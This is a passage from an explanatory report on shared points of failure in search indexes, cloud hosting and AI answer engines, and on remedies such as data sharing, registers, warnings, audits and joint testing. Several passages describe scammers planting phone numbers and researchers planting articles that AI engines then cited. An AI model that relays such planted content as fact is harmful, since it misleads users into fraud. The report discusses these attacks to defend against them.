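In September, the CMA (2026) also updated a proposal to help people choose their search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser. It was still analysing the responses on 5 November (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*). Someone who used the new option to switch from Google to Yahoo would also switch from Google's index to Bing's, so a choice of brands can spread users across existing indexes but cannot create new ones.

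| Measure | Layer it changes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US: share index and user data, license results | Search index | Under appeal |
| EU: share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views | Search index | Ordered in July, appealed in September |
| UK: opt-out for publishers and clearer credits | Web sources and product | Imposed in June |
| UK: fair ranking | Search index | Imposed in June |
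| UK: choice of search provider | Product | Proposed |

### Could sharing spread one index's flaws?

A rival that learns from Google's data may also learn Google's mistakes. Suppose people search for an airline's phone number, and Google ranks a scam page first and the airline's own page third. Of 1,000 people who search, 300 click the scam page and 100 click the airline's. A rival that judges pages only by clicks will rate the scam page three times as good.

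The data on what people saw let the rival correct for the effect of position on clicks. If any first result gets about 300 clicks and any third result about 100, both pages got what their positions would predict, so the clicks are no reason to prefer either. The rival can then rely on other evidence, such as who owns each site. But a company in a hurry may skip the correction.

Whether sharing Google's data increases the risk also depends on what rivals would do without it. With the data, a firm might settle for a partial copy of Google's index instead of building an independent one. But sharing adds some variety if a firm uses the data to start an index when it would otherwise have rented all its results from Bing or closed.

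The risk also depends on whether rivals can resell the data they get from Google. In October 2025, Google (2025) asked Mehta to stop them from selling or sharing it, arguing that resale would defeat the remedy's purpose and violate users' privacy. A ban would prevent dozens of small brands from all relying on Google's index, but it could also make it harder for wholesale suppliers to emerge.

Enforcing the 40% cap in the US judgment requires someone to measure what share of a rival's queries uses Google's results, which Arnao and colleagues say companies do not commonly measure today. If published, these figures would show how much the indexes behind different brands overlap. Regulators could also ask every answer engine to name its index and model suppliers, at little cost.

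#### Public and joint indexes

A new index built from a separate crawl avoids the copying problem. OpenWebSearch.eu, a group of European research organisations, began work on an open web index in 2022 with EU funding. Ecosia, which lost its search results in the Bing outage of May 2024, announced a joint index with the French search engine Qwant later that year.

The main obstacle to an open index is cost, since an index needs constant crawling and spam filtering whether it has a thousand users or a billion. An open index could also become a shared weakness if many small engines relied on it alone. But outsiders could inspect it for missing or planted pages, which they cannot do with Google's or Bing's index.

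### Paying for a second host

Suppose a cloud provider is down for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours. A website that can switch to a second, unrelated provider would be offline only when both are down, about 30 seconds a year. If 5% of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that takes down both, the website would be offline for about 26 minutes. In either case, the second provider avoids more than eight hours of downtime, provided that switching is instant and works.

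If the spare costs $200,000 a year, it pays for itself only if an hour offline costs the business more than about $24,000. Many businesses lose less than that, and they have little reason to count what their customers lose. If an outage costs a business $10,000 an hour and its customers another $20,000, the spare would save more than it costs overall, but the business would lose money by buying it.

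Large providers also have advantages. Timothy Wood, a computer scientist quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How do cloud service outages happen?*, says their size makes them cheaper and can make them better. The Carnegie Endowment's *Effects of Cloud Market Concentration* (2022) lists centralised security as another benefit, but warns that providers everybody depends on may take risks whose costs fall on governments and customers. It says the best market structure is unclear. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) states more firmly that the market is failing, and argues that these failures threaten national security.

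After Amazon's outage in October 2025, public interest groups called for a federal investigation, according to CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*. The article quotes a letter to the Federal Trade Commission saying that many companies and government bodies often rely on a single provider.

Buying more separated systems from the same provider may not be enough. Microsoft had divided its network into separate gateways and regions, but more than 80% of the affected gateway servers still stopped responding in the November 2026 outage, as Komaitis (2026) reports in *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not*.

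The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, responded to that month's outages by calling for stronger antitrust enforcement and interoperability. In *Outage Chaos*, Mir (2026) blames over-reliance on a few cloud companies. EFF's *Tech Monopolies Make Outages Worse* (2026) defines interoperability as making competitors' tools compatible so that customers can switch more easily. In the example above, if compatible tools halved the cost of a spare, the spare would be worth buying for any business that loses more than $12,000 an hour.

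The November outages are mixed evidence for this plan. A Microsoft customer with a compatible email service elsewhere could have kept working. But the trouble at Workday and the Federal Aviation Administration came from those organisations' own systems, including an old router, and more competition among cloud companies would not have fixed it.

A second source of computing would help answer engines withstand failures like the one on 3 September 2026, when Claude had only a partial outage, possibly because Anthropic rents computing from several companies. It would not prevent false answers, because an engine that has the wrong rule on flight compensation will give that rule from either data centre.

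### Registers, warnings and waiting periods

An engine does not need to search the whole web for facts that an authoritative source can confirm, such as a company's phone number. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, already publishes a register with contact details for the firms it authorises. An engine could take a bank's number from that register, or accept an airline's number only from the airline's own website. If it found no number, it could give the web address instead, as Perplexity did when Gizmodo asked about Emirates.

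A register of company phone numbers would address fraud by scammers who plant numbers on hacked websites and in reviews. It would also have helped with ordinary errors, since more than a third of the numbers in Seer Interactive's test did not match the company's page. Someone has to keep the register current and check who requests changes. It also needs an entry for companies that have no phone line, such as Swiggy Instamart, or an engine may search for a number elsewhere.

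A register of company phone numbers that every engine uses is itself a shared component. If a criminal changed one entry, all the engines would give out the fake number. The register could still be worth using. If it listed a wrong number for one company in 10,000, everyone trying to call that company would be at risk, but customers of the other 9,999 would get the right number.

#### Topics with few reliable pages

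Most questions have no register to consult. When few reliable sites cover a topic, an engine could warn the user or decline to answer. Google announced such warnings for ordinary search results in 2022. To judge coverage well, an engine has to count independent sources instead of pages, because copies of one article can make a poorly covered topic look well covered.

The main difficulty with warnings is false alarms. Suppose one question in 1,000 leads to a planted page, and a warning appears on 90% of those questions and on 5% of the rest. In 100,000 questions, users would see 90 justified warnings and 4,995 unjustified ones, and would soon learn to ignore them all. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, nearly half the warnings would be justified. An engine could get closer to that rate by showing warnings only on questions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medicines,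 money or phone numbers.

#### New pages

Engines could also wait before citing a new page from a site that anyone can post on. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with the invented engineering concept, the engines that cited the articles took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so. The publishing platforms provided little protection, because 18 of the 22 tested either reviewed posts within minutes or had no visible review.

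A seven-day wait would have kept the invented concept out of answers for the first week. The researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, so the engines could still have cited them for four days, but a fraudster would not delete anything. So waiting helps only if someone uses the time to find and remove bad pages.

A general delay would also make answers more out of date. Some assistants were still naming Francis as Pope a month after his death, and keeping them from reading new pages would cause more errors like that. To avoid this, engines would have to exempt established news organisations and official sites, which would put new publishers at a disadvantage.

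Checking that a cited page still exists takes less work. Doubao was still citing the deleted articles when the Fudan test ended. One request to the website before each citation could have detected the deletions, although it would add a little time to every answer.

#### Auditing citations

An audit can find weak points before anyone exploits them. Liu and colleagues built a program that types questions into each engine through an ordinary web browser and records the sites it cites. They then tried to open accounts and publish on those sites, and reported the weaknesses they found to the companies and others affected. An engine's own staff could run the same audit every month and review more carefully any site that the engine cites often and strangers can easily post on.

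Independent auditors can do this without a company's permission, but they see only the pages that an engine cites. To tell whether it also found the regulator's page and dropped it, they would need the search results behind each answer. Companies may resist sharing those results because they reveal how the ranking works. Auditors should also check that the cited page supports the claim. In Agnoli and colleagues' study of health questions, the cited page supported only 57% of the statements with citations.

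### What users can check

A traveller who doubts an answer can open the cited page, ask another engine or go straight to the regulator, and these checks catch different errors.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Opening the cited page | Asking another engine | Opening the regulator's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread a correct page | Catches it | Often catches it | Catches it |
| The cited page is false | Seldom catches it | Only if the second engine finds a better page | Catches it |
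| The index has lost the right page | Seldom catches it | Often, if the second engine uses another index | Catches it |
| The rule confuses most models | Catches it if the page is clear | Often misses it | Catches it if the page is clear |

Kohli's test of AI judges showed that disagreement is a more useful signal than agreement. When users check an answer against a second engine, the choice of engine matters, but most users have no way to choose well. For example, Copilot and Yahoo Scout use different models, but both depend on Bing.

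Users cannot be the main defence against errors, since only about 1% of people who see an AI Overview click a link in it. If an engine is wrong on 1% of questions and each check takes two minutes, a careful user will spend more than three hours checking for each error found. Checking is sensible before paying a stranger or giving up a claim, but few people will do it to confirm a film's running time.

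### Testing engines together

None of these measures would show whether shared errors are becoming more or less common. Measuring that would require a joint test like the one described earlier, in which all the major engines answer the same questions on the same day.

Such a test needs many questions. Suppose two engines are each wrong on 5% of 1,000 questions. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about two or three. If the correlation is 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, they will both be wrong on about 21. With only 100 questions, the expected numbers of shared errors are 0.25 and about two, so chance could easily hide the difference.

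NewsGuard comes closest to regular testing for shared errors, because it repeatedly puts the same false claims to ten chatbots. The broadcasters' test was much larger, but its results did not include how often the assistants failed together. No regulator is known to run a regular test of this kind. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google Search and Bing, to assess systemic risks and undergo yearly independent audits, but an audit of one company cannot show which of its mistakes competitors also make.

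A testing body could also plant harmless claims, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested ten engines with the same articles. It would have to choose subjects that nobody else is likely to look up, and keep asking the engines about them after deleting the pages. It would also need to change the subjects and websites each time, or a company could pass by blocking the test pages without improving its defences.

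#### Sharing reports of errors

Cloud companies often publish detailed accounts of their outages, but AI companies seldom do the same for wrong answers. The AI Incident Database collects some cases, such as the cruise fraud, but mostly those that reached the press. A useful report would include the question, the false answer, the pages it was based on, and an estimate of how many people saw it before the company corrected it.

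Sharing such reports could give separate engines one of the main advantages of a single system. In the earlier example, ten engines made the same mistake and misled 100,000 people because each company waited for a complaint from its own users. If the first company to receive a complaint told the other nine, and all ten corrected the mistake at once, the total would fall to 10,000, the same as with one engine.

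Web browsers already do something similar. Chrome, Firefox and Safari can all warn users about dangerous sites from a list that Google maintains. Companies that share corrections to answers would also need protection against false reports. A business could report a rival's real phone number as a scam, or a government could report an embarrassing story as false. If every engine acted on such a report without checking it, they would all remove a true answer. Each company would therefore have to check reports for itself, so corrections would take longer and the total would be above 10,000.
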